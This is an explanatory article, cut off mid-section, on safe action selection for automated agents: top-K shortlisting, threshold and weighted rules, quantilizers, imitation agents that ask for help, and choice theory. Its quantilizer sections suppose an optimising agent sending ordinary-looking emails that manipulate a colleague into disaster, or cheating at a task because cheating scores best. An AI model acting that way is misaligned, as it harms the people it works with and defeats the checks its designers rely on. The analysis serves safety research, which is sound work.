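# Safe action selection by shortlisting high-confidence actions and minimising predicted risk

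## The two-step rule and a worked example

Safe action selection means choosing an automated agent's next action when some of the available actions could cause harm. In one simple two-step method, the agent first shortlists the K actions that its learned policy favours most, where the designer sets K. It then estimates separately how much harm each of these would do and takes the one with the lowest estimate. Increasing K gives the agent more options for avoiding harm, but with a large K it may disregard most of what it has learned about doing its task well.

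*Oracle-Guided Soft Shielding for Safe Move Prediction in Chess* (Rajendran, Arnez and colleagues, 2026) stated the rule in this form for a chess-playing agent. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) had already used the same structure to control simulated electricity grids, with an extra middle step that removes actions that break the grid's operating rules.

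### Confidence and predicted risk

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its state is the information it has at a given moment, such as the position on the board in chess. Its policy is the function that turns a state into an action, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as $a_t = \pi(z_t)$, where $z_t$ is the agent's state at time $t$. Many policies compute a score or probability for every available action before choosing one. This number is the policy's confidence in the action.

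The meaning of a confidence depends on how the policy was trained. The chess network learned by imitating recorded games, so a high confidence means roughly that players in those games tended to make this move in similar positions. The recorded games serve as the reference policy, the trusted source of behaviour. The grid policy learned from reward in a simulator, so its confidences reflect which actions have led to high reward over long runs. Neither kind of confidence measures safety. For example, an imitating network will give high confidence to a natural-looking move that many players make and regret.

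Predicted risk comes from a second model, which takes a state and a candidate action and estimates the harm. In the chess work it is a probability: the chance that the move is a blunder, meaning that it worsens the position by at least 100 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) in the evaluation of Stockfish, a very strong chess program. In the grid work it is a size. Zhou and colleagues simulate the action one step ahead and take the load on the most heavily loaded power line,

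$$\text{Risk} = \max_i \frac{I_i}{I_i^{\max}},$$

where $I_i$ is the current in line $i$ and $I_i^{\max}$ its capacity. A value above 1 means that at least one line is overloaded.

### The top-K rule and its two alternatives

Let $\text{Conf}(a)$ be the confidence of action $a$ in the current state and $\text{Risk}(a)$ its predicted risk. The top-K rule is as follows.

1. Compute $\text{Conf}(a)$ for every available action.
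2. Keep the K actions with the highest confidence. These form the shortlist, $S_K$.
3. Compute $\text{Risk}(a)$ for each action on the shortlist.
4. Take the action with the lowest predicted risk.

As a formula:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in S_K} \text{Risk}(a).$$

The formula doesn't specify how to break ties, but choosing the action with higher confidence seems natural. If a state offers fewer than K actions, all of them are shortlisted. This is less rare than it sounds. For example, a chess player in check may have only three legal moves, so a shortlist of five would include them all, whatever their confidence.

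Rajendran and colleagues test two other ways of combining the same two numbers. The threshold rule (their name for it is action elimination) takes the most confident action whose predicted risk stays within a fixed limit $\delta$:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \text{Conf}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Risk}(a) \le \delta.$$

They set $\delta$ at 0.3. When no move meets the limit, their agent takes the most confident move whatever its risk.

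The weighted rule adds the two quantities together, with a weight $\alpha$ on confidence and the rest on predicted safety:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \left[ \alpha\, \text{Conf}(a) + (1-\alpha)\,(1 - \text{Risk}(a)) \right].$$

Their value for $\alpha$ is 0.6. A larger $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on playing well, a smaller one on avoiding blunders.

### Five actions

Suppose that an agent has five actions to choose from, with these invented numbers:

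| Action | Confidence | Predicted risk | Weighted score, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.520 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.502 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.410 |
| d | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.452 |
| e | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.440 |

With K = 1, the top-K rule chooses a. With K = 2, it chooses b. With K = 3, the shortlist is a, b and c, and the rule still chooses b because it has the lowest predicted risk of the three. With K = 4, it chooses d, and with K = 5, when every action is on the shortlist, it chooses e. As K grows, the predicted risk of the chosen action can only fall or stay the same, because each longer shortlist contains all the shorter ones. The chosen action's confidence also falls, here from 0.40 to 0.08.

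The threshold rule with a limit of 0.10 excludes a, b and c, and chooses d, the more confident of the two that remain. The weighted rule chooses a, which scores 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.52, narrowly ahead of b at 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.502. The same ten numbers lead to four different choices, depending on the rule and its setting.

No rule chooses action c, since b beats it on both measures. The top-4 rule and the threshold rule both choose d, but the weighted rule doesn't choose it for any value of $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ falls from 1, the weighted rule's choice changes from a to b at about 0.55 and from b to e at about 0.37. Action d would overtake b at 0.35, but by then e is ahead of both. Weighted sums in general can miss a reasonable compromise between two goals, however finely the designer tunes the weight.

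The threshold rule has a drawback too, because a stricter limit can lead to a riskier action. Lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.02 makes the rule choose e, the safest action. At 0.01 no action passes, so the chess version of the rule falls back on the action with the highest confidence, which is a, the riskiest of the five.

The top-K rule avoids both problems because it uses only the two orderings, not the sizes of the numbers. If the risk model overstated every risk threefold, the column would read 0.90, 0.36, 0.60, 0.15, 0.06, and the top-3 rule would still select b. The threshold rule with its limit at 0.10 would switch from d to e, and the weighted rule would switch from a to e. A designer who trusts a risk model's ranking of actions but not its numbers therefore has a reason to prefer the top-K rule. Because only the order matters, Zhou and colleagues can also use a line load where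 the chess agent uses a probability, without changing the rule.

The top-3 rule can choose badly because it ignores how much the confidences differ. Suppose the policy gives one action a confidence of 0.97 and spreads the rest thinly over the others. The rule shortlists that action with two that the policy nearly rejected, and treats all three as equals. If the preferred action has a predicted risk of 0.05 and one of the other two has 0.04, the rule chooses that one instead. It rejects an almost certain choice over a difference of one percentage point, which may well be noise. The weighted rule, with scores of about 0.96 and 0.39, would clearly choose the preferred action.

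### K = 1, K = all, and the range between

At K = 1 the shortlist holds a single action, so the risk model has no effect and the agent follows its policy. Zhou and colleagues point out that their method then reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. The nearest standard equivalent is what Murphy's survey calls the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

At the other end, when K equals the number of available actions, every action is shortlisted and the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. Zhou and colleagues object that this takes too long, since a grid can offer tens of thousands of switching actions and the controller would have to simulate each of them, and that it disregards the long-term return. They add that training cannot improve the policy at this setting, because the policy's outputs don't affect what the controller does.

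The second objection is more serious because faster computers would not resolve it. A risk model usually covers one sort of harm over a short horizon. The chess model, for example, estimates whether a move is a blunder, but a move can be pointless without being a blunder. An agent that minimises such an estimate over all possible actions will tend to choose ones that are harmless because they achieve nothing, or that look harmless because the risk model was trained on few similar examples. The policy's confidence adds information the risk model lacks about what competent behaviour looks like in the current state. An intermediate K limits the agent to actions that its policy rates as plausible, while leaving it room to avoid the worst of them. It also reduces a statistical problem, which is that risk estimates contain errors, and the lowest of many estimates is likely to be too low.

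Neither the rule nor the example determines what K should be. In the five-action example, b at K = 3 looks like a sensible compromise only because of the particular numbers used.

### Ambiguous states

Rajendran and colleagues describe the top-K rule as a "middle ground" between performance and safety, and suggest that it improves robustness in ambiguous states. They do not define "ambiguous", which could describe states where several actions look about equally good or states where the models lack the data to tell the actions apart. Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, a study of agents that learn from human demonstrations, distinguish the two. They call a state ambiguous only when the agent cannot choose between several actions with certainty, for instance because the teacher did different things in similar-looking situations. They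 call a state unfamiliar when it differs greatly from every demonstration. In its wider sense, "ambiguous" covers both kinds of state.

This rests on an older distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates it by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person might put even odds on both, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing can settle the coin toss in advance.

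The rules of chess involve no randomness, but a policy that imitates strong players still faces both kinds of uncertainty. Strong players choose different moves in the same position, and more recorded games will not remove that variation. More data would help in a position unlike anything in the training games. The boundary between the two kinds can also shift. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra feature can separate cases that previously overlapped, and knowing who is playing would presumably remove some of the variation among expert moves.

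Confidence alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. Four actions at 0.25 each might mean that experts split evenly over thousands of similar positions, or that the training data contained nothing similar. High confidence does not rule out missing data either. Chernova and Veloso describe training points arranged in a ring, where many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle. They therefore test distance separately, counting a state as unfamiliar when it lies more than three times the average nearest-neighbour distance from the closest demonstration.

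This matters for the choice of K. If experts are split between four good moves, a shortlist of four lowers the quality of play only a little and gives the risk model several options to choose from. But if the policy lacks data, its top four may be close to arbitrary, and the risk model may well lack data in the same states. The claim that shortlisting helps in ambiguous states is therefore much more believable when the ambiguity comes from experts disagreeing.

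In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities. They propose defining uncertainty in terms of the decision instead, as the loss an agent expects even when it takes the best action by its own beliefs. For a shortlist, more data is then useful if it would change which action ranks safest. If the true risk of b lies anywhere between 0.05 and 0.18 while a and c are both above 0.19, the uncertainty about b is large but makes no difference to the top-3 choice.

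### Two senses of exploration

Exploration also has two meanings in this literature, and K affects them differently. The first is considering more options. The chess work measures this with an exploration ratio, which is the number of moves the agent considers or samples from divided by the number of legal moves. In the five-action example, the top-3 rule has a ratio of 3/5, or 0.6.

In reinforcement learning, exploration usually means trying actions to learn from what happens. Murphy describes two simple methods. An ε-greedy policy takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Boltzmann exploration gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated reward, so the agent experiments most when the estimates are close. For two actions with estimated rewards of 4.90 and 5.10, ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 tries the weaker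 one 5% of the time, and the Boltzmann policy at a temperature of 1 tries it 45% of the time.

The top-K rule does not by itself explore in the learning sense. With the same models in the same state, it takes b every time, so the agent collects no outcomes for a or c, whatever its exploration ratio. Zhou and colleagues get this kind of exploration by adding random noise to the policy's parameters during training and recording which noisy versions earn the most. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that an agent with a very low exploration ratio may miss important states when it plays more games later. That is plausible, but the ratio does not measure whether the agent misses them.

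### When every option is dangerous

If the shortlist contains at least one action, the top-K rule picks the one with the lowest predicted risk. When the three shortlisted actions have risks of 0.90, 0.36 and 0.60, as in the tripled column above, the agent takes the action with a risk of 0.36, even though d and e, just outside the shortlist, have risks of 0.15 and 0.06. The rule only compares the shortlisted actions with each other, so no level of risk makes the agent stop or look further down the list.

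This is tolerable in chess, because a player has to move and some positions offer only bad moves. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the source of an agent's uncertainty may not matter when it has to decide, but starts to matter once it can refuse, delay or gather information. Chernova and Veloso's agent pauses and requests a demonstration from its teacher when its confidence is low or the state is unfamiliar, which works only if the task allows pauses. To give a top-K agent a similar option, the designer has to add a limit on absolute risk and a preset cautious action to fall back on when every candidate exceeds that limit.

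## Theory: what restricting the choice guarantees

The top-K rule sets no limit on absolute risk, so any assurance about harm must come from elsewhere, possibly from the reference policy. If people have long done a task without causing much harm, the actions they often take while doing it can't be very harmful.

### A bound from the reference policy

Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the reference policy takes action $a$ in the current state, and let $h(a)$ be the true harm of that action, which is never negative. The reference policy's expected harm is

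$$H = \sum_b p(b)\,h(b).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Hence $p(a)\,h(a) \le H$, and

$$h(a) \le \frac{H}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose the reference policy's expected harm is 0.01 and the agent considers only actions that the reference policy takes at least 5% of the time. Then the harm of any action the agent chooses is at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.20. This bound does not depend on the risk model, so it covers kinds of harm that nobody thought to model. No tighter bound is possible without further information, because all the harm might come from one action with probability 0.05 and harm 0.20.

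The argument fails if harm can be negative, because the good done by some actions can then offset the damage done by others. For example, the reference policy could take an action with harm 1 with probability 0.05, while its other actions have an average harm of −0.042. Its expected harm would be only about 0.01.

Fixing K does not set a minimum probability for the shortlisted actions. If 100 actions are equally likely, each has probability 0.01, and with H = 0.01 the bound is 0.01/0.01 = 1. If harm runs from 0 to 1, that bound rules nothing out, whether K is 3 or 50. A lower rank also caps an action's probability, which weakens its bound. The fifth most likely action can't have a probability above 1/5, because four others are at least as likely, so its bound is at least 5H and may be much higher.

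A designer can use a confidence floor instead of K, or use both. A floor of 0.05 would also stop the top-3 rule from rejecting an action with a confidence of 0.97 over a trivial difference in risk, because the other two actions would fall below the floor. However, a floor makes the length of the shortlist unpredictable. At most 20 actions can pass a floor of 0.05, and none passes if 100 actions are equally likely, so the agent needs a fallback action.

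Two conditions limit the bound's usefulness in practice. First, $H$ is the expected harm in the current state. Strong players may rarely blunder on average but still blunder half the time in some kinds of position. Second, $p(a)$ is the true probability, but an agent normally has only a network's estimate. If the estimate is 0.05 and the true probability is 0.005, the real bound in the example is 2, not 0.20. The problem is worse for the grid controller, because its confidences don't describe the behaviour of any trusted source.

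The bound does say something about the choice of K. Take the five-action example again and suppose that the confidences are the true probabilities of the reference policy. Suppose also that the predicted risks are right as far as they go, but that the reference policy causes a further 0.01 of expected harm which the risk model does not measure. The worst case for each K is then the predicted risk plus the bound on the unmeasured harm:

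| K | Action taken | Predicted risk | Bound on unmeasured harm | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.325 |
| 2 or 3 | b | 0.12 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| 4 | d | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| 5 | e | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.145 |

The best guarantee comes at K = 4. If the unmeasured harm were only 0.001, it would come at K = 5, and if it were 0.05, at K = 2 or 3. So the more harm a risk model misses, the shorter the shortlist should be. (Errors in the harms that the model does measure are a separate reason for caution about a large K.)

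### Quantilizers

An agent that chooses at random can get a better guarantee. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains the motivation with the example of an agent told only to maximise its winnings on the stock market, which does not consider whether it causes a crash. Taylor wanted an agent that pursues such a goal only to a limited degree.

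A quantilizer needs a reference policy, a utility score for each action and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. It works as follows.

1. Rank all actions by utility.
2. Go down the ranking from the best action until the actions passed make up a fraction $q$ of the reference policy's probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

An action in the top fraction has probability $Q(a) = p(a)/q$, and an action outside it has probability 0. If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability above the cut-off counts.

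The guarantee takes one line to prove. No action is more than $1/q$ times as likely under the quantilizer as under the reference policy, so for any harm that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,h(a) \;=\; \frac{H}{q}.$$

With $H$ = 0.01 and $q$ = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 0.10, however many actions there are. If there are 100 equally likely actions, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten best, and the bound is still 0.10. For an agent that always takes the same one of those ten, the bound is 1, which is useless. The improvement comes entirely from choosing at random instead of always taking one rare action.

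In the five-action example, if lower predicted risk counts as higher utility, the ranking from best to worst is e, d, b, c, a. With $q$ = 0.25, the quantilizer takes all the probability of e (0.08) and d (0.12) and 0.05 from b, so it chooses them with probabilities 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20. Its expected predicted risk is 0.054, less than half the 0.12 of the top-3 rule, which always chooses b. Both rules guarantee that expected unmeasured harm is at most four times that of the reference policy.

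Taylor proved that this advantage is general. Among all ways of choosing that guarantee at most $1/q$ times the reference policy's harm, whatever the harm turns out to be, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility. An agent that took some action $a$ with probability greater than $p(a)/q$ would break the guarantee if all the harm lay in that action. Each action's probability is therefore capped at $p(a)/q$, and the agent maximises expected utility by giving the highest-ranked action its full cap, then the next, until the probabilities sum to 1.

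The quantilizer and the top-K rule both use a trusted policy and a risk score, but in the opposite order. The top-K rule shortlists the K actions that rank highest under the trusted policy, then takes the one with the best score. The quantilizer shortlists actions by score, then samples from them using the trusted policy's probabilities. The order matters most for a rare action with the best score. If its probability under the trusted policy is 0.001, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 takes it at most 1% of the time. The top-K rule always takes it if it is on the shortlist, and never takes it if K other actions rank ahead of it.

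A hybrid method draws K actions at random from the reference policy, with repeats allowed, instead of shortlisting the K most confident actions. The agent then takes the drawn action with the lowest predicted risk. That action's harm can't exceed the summed harm of all K draws, and each draw has expected harm $H$, so the expected harm is at most $K \times H$. With K = 5 and $H$ = 0.01, that is 0.05, however many actions are available. Choosing K therefore gives a guarantee if the agent samples the shortlist rather than ranking actions by confidence. Sampling also adapts to the policy's confidence. When one action has a probability of 0.97, all five draws will be that action about 86% of the time, and in those cases the risk model can't change the choice.

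The disadvantage is that the agent behaves inconsistently in the same state and occasionally draws five poor candidates. This is undesirable in tasks such as chess, where the player wants the best move available.

### Sequences of decisions

All of these bounds concern a single decision, and they weaken quickly when the agent makes many. With a floor of 0.05, each action is up to 20 times as likely as under the reference policy. A particular sequence of two actions can be 400 times as likely, and a sequence of three 8,000 times. If the reference policy has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that requires two specific actions, the upper bound on the agent's chance of causing it in two decisions is 4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With a quantilizer at $q$ = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can be ten billion times as likely as under the reference policy.

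Taylor illustrates the problem with two separate games. In each, the player picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The reference policy picks uniformly from this range. A quantilizer with $q$ = 1/8 that treats the games separately always picks from the top eighth in both. The reference policy does so only one time in 64, so if harm occurs only when both numbers are that high, the quantilizer's expected harm is 64 times the reference policy's. If the quantilizer instead treats the pair of numbers as one decision, it picks from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and its expected harm is only 8 times the reference policy's.

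Decisions can be treated separately if their harms add up and no decision affects the circumstances of later ones. The factor for the total harm is then $1/q$, however long the sequence. But Taylor warns against assuming this too readily. In her example, a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and either action is equally normal. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the result as a program after a million trades. No single trade does harm, but a million well-chosen trades could write any program of that length, including a harmful one.

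Chess lies between these extremes. The guarantee still holds for the next move, so in any position, a move that passes the floor is at most 20 times as harmful as the reference policy's average in that position. But the guarantee doesn't limit which positions the agent reaches, and the agent may steer into ones where the reference policy itself does badly.

Imitation learning has a similar difficulty. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, recount an earlier result that if a learner errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the demonstrator's states, its error is bounded by $T^2\varepsilon$ when it acts by itself for $T$ steps. An early mistake can take the learner to states the demonstrator never visited, where it makes more mistakes. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 50 steps, the bound is 2.5.

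One remedy is to quantilize whole plans, so that the factor of $1/q$ applies only once. This needs a reference policy for whole plans, and the agent has to generate and assess enough plans to find the top fraction. An easier remedy is to limit how often the agent departs from the reference policy. If it quantilizes at no more than three decisions with $q$ = 0.5, and samples from the reference policy at the others, the factor is at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, however long the game is. The same reasoning suggests using the top-K rule only in the few states where the predicted risks differ a lot, instead of at every move.

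### Whether ordinary-looking actions are safe

These bounds are appealing because they keep an agent close to ordinary behaviour. One objection is that ordinary behaviour may stop being safe once an optimiser chooses it. For example, a few of the ordinary emails someone could send a colleague might persuade the colleague to do something disastrous, even though every sentence in them is ordinary. A system that searches for effective emails might find one of these every time, whereas a person would write one only by accident.

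If one in a million emails from the reference policy is disastrous, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 sends a disastrous email at most once in 10,000 emails, however ordinary it looks and however well it scores. The top-K rule gives no such guarantee in a large action space. Every complete email has a tiny probability, so the bound for any particular one is useless, and a risk model that can't recognise the disastrous email won't remove it. This is less of a problem in chess, because each position has a limited number of moves and a good policy usually gives a few of them substantial probability.

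A second version of the objection, which Taylor raised herself, is harder to answer. Ordinary actions may have large remote consequences, good and bad, which people can't foresee and which roughly cancel out. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions eventually do 10 units of good and the other half do 10 units of harm. The reference policy breaks even, but the bound counts only harms, so $H$ is 5 and the bound for $q$ = 0.5 is 10. An agent could take a harmful action every time and stay within that bound, and a clever enough agent would do so if its utility score happened to favour the harmful half. The theorem is still true, but "no more than twice the harm of ordinary behaviour" is no longer reassuring, because the agent may do the harm without the good that normally offsets it.

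The usual reply is to restrict quantilizers to tasks where the consequences are contained and success requires doing only somewhat better than people do. That seems right for tasks such as drafting, scheduling or playing a game, but giving up on open-ended tasks is a large concession. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation, with $q$ = 1, keeps any guarantee.

Another criticism is that anyone who distrusts a powerful optimiser limited to a few bits of output should also distrust a quantilizer. Picking the best of 1,024 options takes ten bits, so a quantilizer with $q$ = 1/1,024 should be about as effective as an optimiser limited to ten bits. But the risk depends on what the ten bits select from. If they select from 1,024 plans drawn at random from human behaviour, and one human plan in a million is catastrophic, the list will contain a catastrophic plan only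 about once in a thousand times. There is no reason to expect catastrophic options to be that rare in a list drawn from all possible computer programs. The comparison is therefore sound, but it shows only that a quantilizer is as safe as its reference policy allows.

A more practical problem is that the high-scoring actions may be the harmful ones. If people cheat at a task 1% of the time and cheating always gets the best score, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 always cheats, and one with $q$ = 0.1 cheats 10% of the time. So $q$ has to be well above the frequency of the harmful behaviour, and at that setting the agent may do little better than the people it learned from. LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Quantilization* therefore treats the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than as a practical design.

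### Acting only where the models agree

Every bound so far assumes that the reference policy's probabilities are known. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. The demonstrator's policy is initially unknown to their agent, which learns it while acting and can ask the demonstrator to choose an action instead.

The agent holds a collection of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, the agent then does the following:

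1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model is plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designer sets.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any plausible model gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and with whatever probability is left over it asks the demonstrator.

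Suppose two models remain plausible. One gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The lower probabilities for each action are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7, so the agent asks the remaining 30% of the time. It would never ask if the models gave identical probabilities, and would always ask if they had no action in common.

This keeps the agent from overestimating $p(a)$ as long as the true model is among the plausible ones, so the agent never takes an action unaided with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When the agent asks for help, the demonstrator may pick the same action, which adds to its total probability. If the agent asks with probability $\theta$, the total is at most $(1+\theta)\,p(a)$. In the example this is 1.3 times the demonstrator's probability, compared with 20 times for a floor of 0.05. If the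 agent asks less and less often, the factor approaches 1, so the product of the factors over a sequence of actions grows much more slowly than with a quantilizer's fixed factor.

Hence a good deal depends on whether the requests really do die away. Cohen and colleagues prove that they do, in the sense that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

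where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $w$ is the prior weight of the true model. They also show that the true model remains plausible for ever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. From these results they derive their main theorem: if an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the agent in charge. The event can be any disaster, including one that depends on a long sequence of actions. Unlike earlier theory, the result does not need an environment that restarts after failures.

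The bounds, however, are numerically far too loose to be useful. With five actions, $w$ = 0.01 and $\alpha$ = 0.0001, the right-hand side above is about 1.2 × 10¹⁶. The main theorem gives a probability below 1 after even a single step only if the event has a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ or less under the demonstrator. The theorem therefore shows that the approach works in principle, but a designer could not use it to certify a system. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on $\alpha$ is unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

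The agent did far better in the toy example than the theory guarantees. It recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, and a client leaves once the recommendations clearly fail to match their tastes. The agent begins with about half a million models of the human adviser. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Most steps involve no client, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of the actual recommendations. However, the example was set up so that one of the half-million models was exactly right, which would not be the case with a real adviser.

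Cohen and colleagues name this as the main weakness, along with the choice of $\alpha$, which requires guessing the prior weight of the truth. Another limitation is that the agent must be able to ask and get an answer before it acts. Because the agent only imitates, it also does not avoid the demonstrator's mistakes. A designer could still use the agent's second step to build a shortlist, by training several imitation models and requiring each action to meet the probability floor in all of them. If at least one model were right, or erred only by understating the action's probability, the bound of $H$ divided by the floor would hold, even if nobody knew which model that was.

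### The rule as a theory of choice

Economists have studied shortlisting as a description of how people choose. In the standard theory, a rational person has a single ranking of all options and picks the highest-ranked one available, so removing an option they would have rejected doesn't change their choice. Under the top-K rule, removing a rejected action can change the choice.

Suppose the shortlist holds K = 2 actions. Action x ranks first for confidence and has a predicted risk of 0.3. Action y ranks second and has a predicted risk of 0.1, so the agent takes y. Suppose we then add an action z that ranks between them and has a predicted risk of 0.4. The shortlist becomes x and z, and the agent takes x. Adding z has tripled the predicted risk of the chosen action, even though the agent never takes z. Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2017), in *When more is less*, study the same effect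 in people who consider only some of their options and can end up worse off when given more.

The best-known theory of shortlists is Manzini and Mariotti's *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007). Their decision-maker applies two criteria in a fixed order, using the first to remove every option that another available option beats and the second to choose from the rest. For example, an arbitrator first discards any allocation if another is better for everybody, and then picks the fairest of those left. Suppose c is better than a for everybody, a is fairer than b, and b is fairer than c. From all three, the arbitrator picks b, because c eliminates a and b is fairer than c. But when offered only two at a time, the arbitrator picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. No single ranking can produce this cycle, although each step is sensible.

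Manzini and Mariotti prove that their procedure always satisfies a condition called Expansion, which requires that an option chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the two sets combined. The top-K rule can violate this condition, so it is not a case of their procedure with confidence as the first criterion and risk as the second. In the example, the top-2 rule chooses y from x and y, and from y and z, but chooses x from all three. Manzini and Mariotti describe a commuter with the same pattern, who prefers one route to each of the others when comparing two at a time but doesn't take it when all are open. They show that no number of criteria applied in sequence can reproduce this pattern.

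The reason is that their criteria compare options in pairs, whereas under the top-2 rule x and z eliminate y only together, by taking both places.

*Choice with Limited Capacity* (Geng and Ozbay, 2019) comes closer. Its decision-maker considers everything when there are at most k options, and otherwise uses a criterion to cut the number to k or fewer. This covers the example with x, y and z. The paper mentions a shopper who looks only at the k cheapest items as a case of its model, but such a rule does not fit the model when there are more options, because the criterion compares options in pairs. If a fourth action w ranks last, the top-2 rule keeps y when choosing from x, y and w, and also from z, y and w, so neither x nor z eliminates y on its own. But the rule drops y when x and z are both present.

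Geng and Ozbay also prove that a decision-maker with a capacity of one behaves like a fully rational one. The same is true of the top-K rule when K = 1 or K covers every action, because only one ranking then matters and added options can't distort the choice. Inconsistency appears only at values of K in between, which is where the rule is useful. In *Shortlisting*, an earlier paper on committees that draw up shortlists, Manzini and Mariotti (2006) found that rational committees can jointly make irrational choices only if they disagree. Likewise, if the policy and the risk model ranked all actions alike, the top-K rule would always be consistent, but the risk model would be unnecessary.

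Whether the inconsistency is a defect depends on where the options come from. In chess, the rules and the position fix the list of legal moves. Nobody can add a move without changing something else, so the agent never faces both menus in the example. Adding an option might also give the agent some reason to change its choice. If its confidences are probabilities, adding a popular z means the reference policy takes y less often, which worsens the bound on y's unmeasured harm. But that hardly justifies going from a risk of 0.1 to one of 0.3.

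The case for calling it a defect is much stronger when someone else can influence the list. A person who wants the agent to take x need only supply plausible alternatives until y drops off the shortlist. A designer can also cause this by accident. If two nearly identical versions of x are listed as separate actions, they fill both places at K = 2, and the agent never assesses y. A larger K gives some protection. With K = 5 and y in second place, four more actions would have to rank above y to push it off the shortlist.

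Of the alternatives, the threshold rule is consistent as long as new options leave the order of the old ones unchanged. This is because it amounts to a single ranking, which puts every action within the risk limit above every action outside it and orders each group by confidence. The weighted rule is consistent only if the scores stay fixed, but probabilities change when an action is added because they must add up to 1. In the five-action example, the rule narrowly prefers a to b. If a new and very risky action received 30% of the probability and the others shrank in proportion, the scores of a and b would become 0.448 and 0.457, and the rule would switch to b. A probability floor has the same weakness, since an action at 0.06 would drop to 0.042 and fail a floor of 0.05.

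A designer who keeps the top-K rule can reduce the problem by merging near-identical actions before shortlisting. It also helps to rerun the rule with a larger K. If the choice changes to an action with a much lower predicted risk, as it would from x to y in the example, the shortlist was probably too short for that state.

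## Theory: how the number of options kept changes the risk

A larger K can let the rule find a safer action, but only if the risk model is right about that action. If the model is wrong, the longer shortlist just adds another chance of error. The best K therefore depends mainly on how accurate the risk model is and which actions it misjudges.

### With an exact risk model

As the five-action example illustrated, a longer shortlist never raises the predicted risk of the chosen action. If the risk model is exact, it never raises the true risk either. Let $R_K$ be the true risk of the action that the top-K rule takes, and let $a_{K+1}$ be the next action in order of confidence. Then

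$$R_{K+1} = \min\{R_K,\ \text{Risk}(a_{K+1})\} \le R_K.$$

With an exact model, increasing K doesn't make the chosen action riskier, but it can make the action less useful. Suppose a delivery robot's usual route carries a collision risk of 0.050, and standing still in the corridor carries 0.049. Once K is large enough to include standing still, the robot chooses it and stops delivering.

This result also requires the model's predicted risk to include all the harm that follows from an action. Suppose action y has a risk of 0.05 now and leads to a state where the best option has a risk of 0.01, while action x has a risk of 0.02 now and leads to a state where the best option has a risk of 0.30. If y ranks first for confidence and x second, an agent that compares only immediate risks takes y at K = 1 and x at K = 2. Its total risk over the two steps rises from about 0.06 to 0.31, even though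 the model predicts the risk of each step exactly.

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, prove a version for sequences of decisions. Their agent samples N actions from a model trained to imitate recorded behaviour and takes the one with the highest estimated long-run reward. If those estimates are exact for an agent that keeps choosing actions this way, increasing N never makes the policy worse.

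### Selection error

Risk models make errors, so picking the action with the lowest estimated risk favours actions whose risk the model underestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is right on average and has a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

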